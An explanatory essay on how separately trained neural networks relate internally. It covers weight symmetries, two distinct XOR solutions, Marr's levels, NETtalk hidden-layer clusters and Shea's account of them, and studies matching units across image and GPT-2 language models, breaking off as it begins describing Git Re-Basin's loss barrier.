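# What separately trained neural networks share when they solve the same task, and how to describe it

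## What can differ between two networks that compute the same function?

An artificial neural network is a computing system built from many simple connected units. It learns from examples, without anyone writing down the steps it should follow, and training normally starts from random numbers. Two networks with the same design and the same examples can therefore learn the same task but differ internally, though some of the differences are trivial. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1980s about what such networks have in common beyond their answers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, now investigate the same question by experiment.

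### Units, weights and random starts

Input units receive the data and output units hold the result. The hidden units between them get their roles from training, not from the designer. Each connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and applies an activation function to the sum. The simplest activation function is a threshold, which makes the unit's activity 1 if the sum reaches some value t and 0 otherwise. Networks that learn usually have smoother functions, because training depends on calculating how a small change in a weight would change the error, and a small change usually leaves a threshold unit's activity the same.

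For a given input, the activity levels of all the units in a layer form a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a layer of 80 units, this vector has 80 entries, so it is a point in an 80-dimensional space called the layer's state space. With two hidden units, the state space is a plane, and if both are threshold units, the only possible activation vectors are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

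The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* illustrates training with a network that sorts photographs of faces into male and female. The weights start at random values. The trainer presents a photograph, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to bring the output closer to that answer. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate the adjustments, starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers. The random starting weights and the order of the examples together make up the seed of a training run.

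Networks start with random weights because, if all the weights were equal, every hidden unit in a layer would get the same correction at every training step, and the units would remain copies of one another. Unequal starting weights let the units learn different roles, and which unit learns which role depends partly on the random seed.

### Differences that are only relabelling

Suppose we swap two hidden units in a trained network with a single hidden layer of 80 units, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. Every sum in the next layer has the same terms in a different order, so the list of weights changes but the output stays the same for every input. The 80 units can be ordered in 80! ways, about 7 × 10^118, and each order is a different setting of the weights that computes the same function.

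For deeper networks, *Model Merging* (2026) multiplies the factorials of the layers together, so a second hidden layer of 80 units would square the figure. These are maximum counts. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) points out that a network reaches the maximum only when no two units in a layer have the same weights, since swapping identical units changes nothing.

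Reordering is one case of a wider phenomenon. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define a functional symmetry as a transformation g of the weights θ that leaves the network's function f alone:

$$f(g\cdot\theta,\, x) = f(\theta,\, x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every input } x.$$

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, an observation credited to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Other changes that preserve the function depend on the activation function. Some units pass a positive sum on unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights, including its bias, and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. Other units have an S-shaped activation function that is symmetrical around zero. Flipping the sign of all the incoming weights,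 including the bias, and all the outgoing weights of such a unit also leaves the output unchanged.

The freedom is largest where no activation function intervenes, because one can then replace a layer's units with any invertible mixture of them and undo the mixing in the next layer. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have this freedom in their attention mechanism, which compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector. Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible mixing of the query's coordinates cancels out if the key's coordinates are mixed in a matching way. It is therefore doubtful that a query's fifth coordinate, for example, stands for anything in particular, since an equivalent network could have almost anything in that position.

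Spare capacity allows further differences. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) separates the generic symmetries (reordering, rescaling, sign flips) from those that exist only because a network has more units than it needs. For example, if a surplus unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. Changing them still alters the layer's activation vectors, and with them the distances between points in state space. So a difference in activation vectors doesn't prove that two networks do their task differently.

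### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Some differences remain under any relabelling, and a task as small as exclusive-or (XOR) can show one. XOR takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is yes when exactly one of them is 1. *Learning Internal Representations* (1986), an early treatment of how networks can train their hidden units, uses XOR as a classic example of a task that networks can't do without such units, because the input patterns that overlap least must produce the same answer.

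A single threshold unit with weights v and w and threshold t cannot compute XOR. It must stay off for 00, so t must be above 0. It must turn on for 10 and 01, so v and w must each be at least t. Their sum is then at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit also turns on for 11, when it should stay off.

A network with two hidden units can compute XOR in more than one way. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) gives working weights for every solution with two hidden units and one output unit. Two of these solutions will serve as network A and network B.

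- **Network A.** The first hidden unit computes OR: it comes on when 13x + 13y ≥ 6. The second computes AND: it comes on when 9x + 9y ≥ 13. The output unit weighs them at 14 and −15 with a threshold of 6, so the answer is yes when OR is on and AND is off.
- **Network B.** The first hidden unit computes "x without y" (11x − 12y ≥ 7) and the second "y without x" (−12x + 11y ≥ 7). The output unit gives both a weight of 14, again with a threshold of 6, so the answer is yes when either is on.

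| Input (x, y) | Hidden state in A | Hidden state in B | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0,0) | (0,0) | no |
| 01 | (1,0) | (0,1) | yes |
| 10 | (1,0) | (1,0) | yes |
| 11 | (1,1) | (0,0) | no |

Network A also illustrates relabelling. Exchanging its two hidden units gives another network in Bland's list, with the same nine numbers in a different order and the same behaviour. Yet the two networks' weights differ so much that averaging them destroys the function. In the averaged network, both hidden units have weights of 11 and 11 and a threshold of 9.5, the output unit gives each a weight of −0.5, and the output is "no" for every input.

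Reordering the hidden units cannot turn A into B. A maps the inputs 01 and 10 to the same hidden state, whereas B maps them to different states and maps 00 and 11 to the same one. Reordering the units only swaps the two coordinates of every hidden state, so it doesn't change which inputs share a state. Neither does inverting a unit, so that it is on where it used to be off and off where it used to be on, and adjusting the output unit to match. This is the threshold unit's counterpart of a sign flip.

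A threshold unit with two inputs can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes/no functions (all except XOR and its complement), so three units allow 14³ = 2,744 combinations. Bland found that 16 of these compute XOR. They fall into eight pairs, and the members of each pair differ only in the order of the hidden units. If replacing a hidden unit's function with its opposite also counts as relabelling, four pairs are variants of A and four are variants of B, so A and B are the only two solutions for a network of this size.

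The two networks give the same output for every input in the truth table, but silencing a hidden unit affects them differently. Without its AND unit, A outputs yes for 11, which is its only error. Without its OR unit, it outputs no for everything, which is wrong for two inputs. Silencing either hidden unit in B makes the output wrong for exactly one input. The networks can also differ on inputs outside the task. When x and y are both 0.6, which the truth table does not cover, A outputs yes and B outputs no with the weights above. "The same function" is always relative to a set of inputs, and people have checked networks in practical use on only a small fraction of the inputs those networks could receive.

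Two networks can also differ by more than the order of their units but by less than A and B do. For example, an OR unit can have weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 0.5, or weights of 10 and 10 with a threshold of 9.9. Bland puts networks that differ only in this way into one class, because their corresponding units compute the same functions of 0s and 1s. The networks therefore carry out the same steps with different weights.

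All this is tidier with threshold units than in a network trained by backpropagation, where activities are graded. In one of Bland's examples, the second hidden unit never comes on when the units are threshold units, and the network fails to compute XOR. With smooth units and the same weights, the network computes XOR almost perfectly, because the second hidden unit has an activity of about 0.38 for the input 00, and its outgoing weight of −37 is enough to turn the answer to no. A description that treats units as simply on or off would miss this effect.

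Which solution a training run reaches depends on where it starts. For smooth units, Bland found paths from the point where all weights are zero to each of the 16 solutions, along which the error never rises. Small differences in the starting weights can therefore determine whether training reaches A or B. For threshold units, he also calculated what share of the weight settings within a fixed range produces each solution. Together the 16 solutions take up about 0.076% of the settings, and adding up his figures gives the B family twice the volume of the A family. These volumes are at most suggestive of how often training would find each, since training does not pick weight settings at random. The amount of variation between seeds in larger networks has to be measured.

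### Levels of description

The terms for describing where A and B differ come from David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), which sets out three levels for understanding any information-processing machine. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) explains them with Marr's example of a cash register. At the computational level, which covers what the machine does and why, the register does addition. At the level of representation and algorithm, it might use Arabic numerals and the schoolbook rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. At the implementational level, the digits might be positions of a notched metal wheel or electrical states in a circuit. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register, but with quite different physical parts.

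Under this scheme, A and B have the same computational description, exclusive-or, but different algorithms. A and its reordered copy have the same computational description and algorithm, and differ only in which unit carries which intermediate result.

McClamrock argues that nothing fixes the number of levels in Marr's scheme at three. A computer can run one program on top of another, each with its own steps, and how many such layers a system has is an empirical question. He thinks Marr really supplied three kinds of question to ask about any layer: what its structure is, what its parts contribute to the whole, and what implements its basic steps. In the description of A given above, computing OR is one basic step, but one layer down it becomes two multiplications, an addition and a comparison. A coarser description, in which the network makes two tests and then combines the results, fits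 A and B equally well. Whether two networks share an algorithm can therefore depend on how finely one describes the steps, and anyone who claims that they do should say how detailed a description they are using.

Philosophers call a property multiply realizable when different underlying structures can have it. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s with the example of pain, which creatures with very different nervous systems all seem to feel. McClamrock describes how one explanation can then cover many systems. An account of how transistors, resistors and capacitors make an amplifier holds for any amplifier of that design, whatever its components are made of. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses the term more strictly and requires the mechanism to differ as well as the material. A spring mousetrap and a glue mousetrap qualify, but two corkscrews made of different materials do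 not if both work by driving in a screw and pulling. By this standard A and B qualify, but A and its reordered copy do not, because they share a mechanism.

### One task with many networks, one network with many explanations

A and B are an example of multiplicity across networks, in which different networks solve the same task by different internal means. Neither is in dispute, because anyone can read the weights and check the hidden states in the table.

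Multiplicity within a network is distinct from differences between networks. It occurs when several explanations of how a single network with fixed weights works all pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it exhaustively for circuits, meaning subsets of its units and connections that would produce the behaviour on their own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Even network A, with only two hidden units, leaves some room for different explanations.

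The two problems require different evidence, though they are easy to confuse because both end with several explanations for one behaviour. Multiplicity across networks concerns how training turns out, so researchers can study it by training more networks and comparing them. Training more networks does not help with multiplicity within a network, where the open question is which tests an explanation has to pass. Multiplicity within networks also makes it harder to compare them. If several explanations fit each of two networks, a researcher may be able to pick a pair of explanations that match or a pair that do not, so whether the networks "share an algorithm" depends partly on that choice.

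## Why would a complete account of every unit not be enough?

Networks A and B are so small that anyone can work out from the weights what each hidden unit computes. This quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that converts English spelling into speech sounds, has 80 hidden units, and its builders could give a definite role to only a few of them. But they could describe the hidden layer as a whole, and the same description fitted three networks with quite different weights. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has argued, partly from this result, that even a complete list of units and weights leaves something unexplained.

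### NETtalk from three random starts

English spelling is only partly regular. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) showed that a small network could learn many of the regularities and a good share of the exceptions from examples.

NETtalk receives seven letters at a time and must produce the sound of the middle one. It has 203 input units, 29 for each of the seven positions: one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. Of the 26 output units, 21 stand for features of articulation, such as voicing or the height of a vowel, and five for stress and syllable boundaries. A phoneme (one of the elementary sounds of English) is a combination of these features, and the experimenters took the phoneme whose code was closest to the output as the network's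 answer. The network has 18,320 connections, and each of its 309 units has an adjustable threshold, for 18,629 weights in all.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained this network on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary until it got 95% of the phonemes right. By damaging the weights at random, they estimated that each weight needs only about 4 bits of precision, so the network stores about 80,000 bits. That is too few to memorise the whole dictionary, whose 20,012 words and their pronunciations take up nearly 2,000,000 bits. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the same 1,000 words, got 77% of the phonemes right across the whole dictionary, so it must have learned something general about English pronunciation.

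Examining the hidden units individually did not reveal much about what organised the layer's activity. About a fifth of them were highly active for any given input. One responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore examined the layer as a whole, hypothesising that letter-to-sound correspondences organised its activity. The training words contained 79 such correspondences, including the hard "c" of "cat" and the soft "c" of "city". For each correspondence, they averaged each hidden unit's activity over every occurrence in the training words. This gave them 79 vectors of 80 numbers each, or 79 points in an 80-dimensional state space.

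They then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one is left. The joins form a tree, and the last one marks the broadest division. In NETtalk, that division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Among the vowels, the next most important factor was the letter, while the consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded.

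Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the three trees were the same apart from some details. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also could not find units in different networks that had the same function. Reordering a layer's units does not change any distance in state space, so three reordered copies of one network would also have produced matching trees. But the copies' units would have matched too, so the three networks were probably not just reordered copies of one another.

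They concluded that we should expect to find a network's invariant properties "at the level of functional groupings of cells" and not in single neurons or synapses. They extended this to brains, suggesting that the detailed wiring of the cerebral cortex may not reveal much about what the cortex does.

Three networks are a small sample for that conclusion. Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave no figure for how well the trees agreed, and numerical comparisons of distances came only later. Clustering produces a tree from any set of points, even random ones, so only the agreement between the trees is evidence. They also averaged over all the occurrences of each correspondence, so their trees cannot show whether some occurrences lay far from the average.

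### Shea's argument for clusters

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues that a complete account of one network's mechanism is too specific to that network. He is answering a sceptic who thinks that networks work by "brute associationism", meaning that a network has enough spare capacity to fit its training examples and there is nothing more to understand about how it does so. Shea grants that in one sense we already know everything about the mechanism, because the architecture, weights and activation function determine the response to every possible input. But networks with the same design and training examples usually end up with weights that have no obvious similarity, and yet they all perform the task. Explaining each network by its own weights gives a separate explanation for each one, and doesn't show whether they succeed for a common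 reason.

He therefore looks for a description that meets four conditions:

1. It abstracts away from particular activation vectors and weights.
2. It captures an underlying property of the network that could be the mechanism by which the network performs its task.
3. It generalises to other networks trained on the same task.
4. It forms part of an explanation of why the network gets new inputs right.

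A description can easily meet some of these conditions and miss others. "It converts spelling into sound" is true of all three NETtalk networks but leaves out the mechanism. A table of one network's weights contains its whole mechanism but doesn't describe the other networks. Shea thinks interpreting hidden units one at a time also fails. Researchers who do this look for what the inputs that activate a unit have in common, and they tend to find a complicated mixture of properties that is rarely the same in two networks.

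Shea himself proposes using clusters. One takes every training input that the trained network classifies correctly, plots its activation vector in the hidden layer's state space, and groups the points that lie close together relative to the spread of the whole set. Shea calls these clusters "vehicles of content", meaning the states of the network that represent something. He also calls them a syntax, in a minimal sense that does not settle whether they are symbols. A cluster represents the property its members share, if that property distinguishes them from the other clusters in the layer and is relevant to the output. In NETtalk, for example, one cluster would represent that the middle letter has a vowel sound. Shea made the case again in a journal article, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

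Why should distance in state space have any causal importance? Shea's answer is that the weights stay constant after training, so the activity of the next layer depends only on the activation vector it receives. Two inputs whose vectors lie close together are similar starting points for the same calculation. One can make this precise. If h and h′ are the two activation vectors and W is the matrix of outgoing weights, then the sums that reach the next layer differ by W(h − h′), and

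$$\lVert W(h-h')\rVert \;\le\; \lVert W\rVert \,\lVert h-h'\rVert ,$$

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The closer the two points are, the smaller the greatest possible difference in what the next layer receives.

How close is close enough depends on the outgoing weights. If they are large, as in Bland's smooth XOR network, a distance that looks small on a plot can determine the output.

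Shea's further claim that nearness is the only way to ensure similar treatment by the next layer seems too strong. NETtalk's 80 hidden units feed 26 output units, so there are at least 54 independent directions in which the activation vector could change without changing the summed input to any output unit. Two points can be far apart along those directions and still produce exactly the same output. The ordinary distances that Sejnowski and Rosenberg used include such differences, so a cluster found with them doesn't automatically reflect how the next layer treats its members. One could fix this, in the spirit of Shea's proposal, by weighting each direction according to its effect on the next layer before looking for clusters.

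Clusters explain how a network can succeed on new inputs. A word that was not in the training set produces input patterns that the network has never received. If their activation vectors fall into existing clusters, the next layer processes them like the familiar inputs in those clusters. According to Shea, this explains correct answers only if the new inputs fall into those clusters because they share a task-relevant property with the training inputs. He cites several studies in which new inputs tended to fall into existing clusters, and others in which networks with no clusters in a hidden layer also failed on new inputs. The account also covers errors. If an input falls into a cluster but lacks the property that the cluster represents, the network has misrepresented it and usually produces a wrong output.

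Shea illustrates failure with a story about a network that learned to separate photographs of tanks from photographs without them, but failed badly on a new batch. Someone had taken all the tank pictures in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light. In Shea's terms, it had picked up on a property that all its training examples of tanks shared but that had nothing to do with tanks. Nobody involved published the study, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

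NETtalk supports this part of the argument less well than it supports the claim about shared structure. Sejnowski and Rosenberg built their trees from the training words, so the trees don't show where new words would fall. They also found that a network with no hidden units reached 82% on the 1,000 common words, compared with 98% for one with 120 hidden units. A network can evidently get most phonemes right without a hidden layer in which clusters could form, so good performance alone isn't evidence of hidden clusters. Clusters might explain how a network gets the rest right, where the correct sound depends on combinations of neighbouring letters.

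Networks can also succeed at the same task without sharing clusters. Networks A and B both compute XOR but group its inputs differently. Shea can accept this, because he asks only that a description be *able* to cover several networks. He also mentions networks that learned the same task with quite different arrangements of points. How often separately trained networks share clusters is therefore an empirical question.

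### Are clusters only a convenience?

A critic might say that Shea conceded too much at the start. If the weights determine every response, then the causal explanation is complete without clusters, and clusters are just a convenience for people who can't take in 18,629 numbers. Paul Churchland, one of the main philosophical advocates of connectionism, held that the causal laws of a network's development apply to individual weights and not to divisions of its state space.

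The philosopher Andy Clark answered this with a distinction from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Sutton (1995) sets out and criticises his answer in a chapter of *Perspectives on Cognitive Science*. Suppose that a glass vessel full of gas breaks when the gas gets hotter. The immediate cause is that particular molecules hit particular parts of the wall. But the rise in temperature also explains the break, because it made it likely that some molecules or other would hit the wall hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" the result without being one of the events that produce it. Clark thought that a cluster analysis explains a network's success in the same way. It leaves out the actual causes but applies to every network that has the same clusters, whatever its weights.

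Sutton agrees that such explanations are valuable but thinks Clark has not explained why they work. For Clark, a level of explanation is legitimate if it is interesting and useful. Sutton objects that people also found phlogiston (a substance that burning things were supposed to release) interesting and useful, and it did not exist. He wants the entities in an explanation to be real, causally active, and reducible to those of another level, at least in a weak sense. For this, it is enough that the higher-level property supervenes on lower-level ones, which roughly means that nothing can change at the higher level unless something changes at the lower. This kind of reduction doesn't eliminate anything. Haircuts and crumpled shirts are real, even though they come in endlessly many physical forms.

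Clusters in a network seem to pass Sutton's test. The weights and inputs together determine where every point lies, so the clusters cannot change unless the weights or inputs do. Shea's argument about nearness covers the causal part of the test, at least when the distances reflect the outgoing weights. So the critic is right that clusters are nothing beyond the units and weights, but it doesn't follow that they are only a convenience.

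Some purposes require the unit-level account. An engineer who wants to know exactly what NETtalk will output for a given string of letters, or what would happen if a connection were missing, needs the weights. Knowing that the network's activation falls in the vowel cluster isn't enough, because the cluster contains all the vowels and the network has to produce the right one. Shea accepts that a finer description is necessary wherever a point's position within its cluster affects later processing.

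The unit-level account doesn't explain why the three networks agree. With all 55,887 weights from the three networks, we could predict every output exactly, but we wouldn't know what to expect inside a fourth network until somebody also found the clusters. Once we knew about the clusters, we'd expect the fourth network to separate vowels from consonants too. That expectation could be wrong, so the clusters add a testable claim about new networks as well as a shorter description of what we already knew.

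A tree can be cut at any height, giving anywhere from two groups to 79. The three networks agreed on the broad divisions but differed in some details, so whether they have "the same clusters", like whether they have the same algorithm, depends on how detailed the description is.

### Is a trained network a theory?

A network may also perform a task without explaining anything about it. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. A psychologist who wanted to know how people read aloud would learn little from having the 18,629 numbers that define a network that can do it. McCloskey was writing about human cognition, but his point applies here too.

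Green (1998), in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, raised a related objection by comparing networks with Mendel's theory of heredity. Mendel could not observe genes, but each gene in his theory had a definite role, and the theory correctly predicted the proportions of traits in later generations. If a network's units and connections are supposed to be theoretical entities like genes, there are hundreds or thousands of them, and most don't correspond to anything in the task. Green thought connectionists could answer this objection only by making their networks literal models of the brain.

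Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, had already proposed a different solution. Researchers can use a network to implement a theory they already have, or they can treat connectionism as a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. In the second case, they explain something by combining those principles with facts about the particular domain. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, gives the example of a model of word reading that Seidenberg built with James McClelland. Its theoretical claims were not about any particular unit or weight. They were that readers have no explicit stored entry for each word, and that a single process handles regular, irregular and made-up words, where the traditional account had two.

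Goldsmith answered Green by arguing that scientists, not models, put forward theories, and that a connectionist explanation is built from descriptions of how a network functions as a whole. His best example is a study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make both visual errors and errors of meaning. An earlier network had produced the same combination of errors when damaged. Plaut and Shallice varied the task definition, architecture, training procedure and evaluation method, and the combination of errors hardly changed. In all the versions, the pattern of activity for each familiar word's meaning was a stable attractor, a state towards which the network's activity settles from nearby states.

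McCloskey's point seems correct about the weights, but it supports Shea's view more than it weakens it. If a table of weights is not a theory, someone has to extract a more general description from the network, as Shea's conditions require. Seidenberg's answer explains why networks of a certain kind behave as they do across many tasks, but not which groupings or intermediate steps a given network uses. Plaut and Shallice found the stable attractors only because they examined what had developed inside the trained networks.

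### Explaining by the training conditions

The remaining reply is that the common hierarchy does need explaining, but we may not need to describe the trained networks to explain it. The three NETtalk networks had the same training words, architecture and learning rule, and perhaps these are enough to explain the hierarchy.

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording generalised this idea in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights and is far harder to understand than the code. They conjectured that the same is true of brains, and suggested that neuroscientists focus on learning and development.

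There are good reasons to think this is true of NETtalk. The experimenters chose an output code that already treats vowels and consonants differently. It describes vowels by height (high, medium or low) and most consonants by features such as "stop" or "nasal", and it also codes stress differently for the two. Every network that learned this code had to produce different outputs for vowels and consonants, so it isn't very surprising that all three hidden layers separated them. The same goes for the network's errors. It often confused the "th" of "thesis" with the "th" of "these", whose codes differ only in voicing.

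The training conditions don't always determine the grouping so directly. Shea describes a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned to answer questions about family relationships and became sensitive to people's age and nationality, although neither was an input or an output. It is also hard to see from NETtalk's output code alone why the vowels should group by letter and the consonants by sound. Still, both results presumably come from the data and the learning rule in some way, and an explanation of why they arose would have to refer to these.

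Explaining how a trained network came about doesn't explain how it works. Suppose an engineer copies NETtalk's final weights into a second machine. The copy has never been trained, but it pronounces English exactly as well as the original. How it turns letters into sounds must therefore depend on its present weights and activity. The original's training can only explain how the weights came to have those values.

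Knowing the training conditions is also not always enough to tell what a network has learned. Someone who knew everything about a training run on XOR except the seed could not say whether it would produce network A or network B. If the story of the tanks were true, the network could have learned about either tanks or light from the same photographs. The researchers would have had to examine the trained network or test it on new pictures to find out which.

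Networks can also develop similar structure when their training conditions differ. Shea draws on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, whose numerical comparison found similar arrangements of points in networks with different input codes and different numbers of hidden units. Those networks all learned the same classification of the same colour samples, so the task could still explain the similarity, but the finding counts against a purely architectural explanation.

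Shea's account itself needs some of this history. He identifies clusters by the training inputs that the network gets right, and he thinks what a cluster represents depends partly on how the network developed. In a full explanation of the agreement between the NETtalk networks, the words, the output code and the learning rule would explain why separate training runs arrive at the same division, and the clusters would explain how each trained network uses that division to pronounce a word.

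## How much do separately trained networks differ in their units and their behaviour?

Sejnowski and Rosenberg found no units with the same function in different NETtalk networks. Later researchers compared every unit in one network with every unit in another and found close counterparts for some. The number depends on the layer, the size of the network and the strictness of the test. Networks with nearly equal test scores can also behave quite differently.

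### Pairing units one to one

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks from different random starting weights to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The first five layers of each network are convolutional, meaning that each unit applies the same small detector at every position in the image.

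To compare two units, Li and colleagues ran the same images through both networks and calculated the correlation between the units' activities. A correlation of 1 means the activities rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The first layer has 96 units in each network, which gives a 96 × 96 table of correlations. They then matched the units in two ways. One method gives each unit its most highly correlated counterpart, even if several units share a partner. The other allows each unit only one partner and picks the pairing with the highest total correlation.

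For most first-layer units, both methods chose the same partner. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because the networks use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no one-to-one partner correlated above 0.5 |
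|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Many units in the first two layers that had no single partner in the other network matched a small group of its units instead. Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activity from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The predictions used 4.7 units on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. A separate clustering analysis of the second layer found four units in one network and three in another that all responded to green objects. The two networks seem to cover the same small region of state space but divide it among their units differently.

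Other first-layer units had no good counterpart even when several units could be matched to the same partner, and their best correlations were only about 0.3. Li and colleagues interpreted these units as rare features that a network learns in only some training runs.

The results for deeper layers are harder to interpret because even a weighted sum of all the units predicted poorly there, and Li and colleagues did not know why. In the fourth layer, the prediction error was 0.478 without a penalty and 0.423 with a mild one. The unpenalised sum could have used the same weights as the penalised one, so some of its error must have come from the fitting. The 92% in the table therefore shows that single units rarely match in that layer, but it does not show that the two layers do different things.

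### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they compared five copies of GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, at each of two sizes, small and medium. Other researchers had trained the copies from different seeds. The "neurons" are the hidden units in the model's feed-forward layers, which alternate with its attention layers. Because the copies of each size had the same architecture and training data, Gurnee and colleagues expected them to agree more than models that also differed in other ways.

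They recorded each neuron's activity over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron i in the first model, they looked for the most highly correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four models. A large model has so many neurons that some will correlate by chance, so they subtracted a baseline, for which they replaced each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}-\max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}\Big)$$

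Here ρ is the correlation with neuron j of model m, and ρ̄ is the correlation with mixture j. If single neurons had no special status, the mixtures would match as well as the neurons do, and the score would be near zero.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that they had no principled reason to choose that threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this definition, a little over 1%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is from another model family.

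Many of the universal neurons have roles that are easy to describe. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to a comma in the previous position, the position in the text, negation, plurals, or topics such as medicine. Towards the end of the model, most universal neurons act directly on the prediction. One lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.

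Separately trained networks also share some patterns that can be seen without matching individual neurons between them. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens become more common after the middle layers, and neurons that lower it outnumber them near the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues still take the low share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does.

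Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five small models through training. The share of neurons that counted as universal, judged separately for each pair of models, rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The threshold affects the share more than training time does. At 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4 and only 2.41% passed 0.6.

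They also found that silencing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than silencing all the others did. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-2 small can almost do without about 94% of its feed-forward neurons. This is surprising, and I would want to see the experiment repeated before relying on it. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so silencing one removes more than silencing a typical neuron does.

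Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that larger models share more neurons, but that these make up a smaller fraction of the total. They count two neurons as a match if each is the other's most highly correlated counterpart. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have three to five times as many matches, and the matched fraction would fall to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend.

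They explain this as competition for limited space. Suppose that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, and that the value of the r-th most important feature falls off as r^−β, with β above 1. Let s_r measure how completely one neuron is devoted to feature r. If the total of all the s_r cannot exceed κN, where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant, the best allocation maximises

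$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N .$$

At the optimum, a little more space adds the same benefit for every feature that has any space, so r^−β/(1 + s_r) is constant across those features. This gives s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to some cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The total space used grows as r₀^β, so r₀ grows only as N^(1/β). Neurons devoted to one important feature match across networks, while the rest mix many features in ways that differ from network to network. The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2, but nobody measured β separately, so the agreement only weakly supports the model.

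The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew. One matched neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 0.98 out of 1 at picking out JavaScript from code in several languages, while an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

Dravid and colleagues compared models from different families, with different designs and training data, rather than different seeds of one model, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues. Requiring two units to be each other's best match is also a looser test than requiring their similarity to pass a fixed threshold, because the best match may still be poor.

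### Averaging two networks

Another way to test whether two networks have corresponding units is to average the networks. Averaging network A with its reordered copy destroyed the XOR function, but restoring the original order before averaging would give network A again. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) applied this idea to separately trained networks, whose units correspond only approximately, if at all.

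They reorder the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, and then move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. If L is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights after reordering, the loss barrier is

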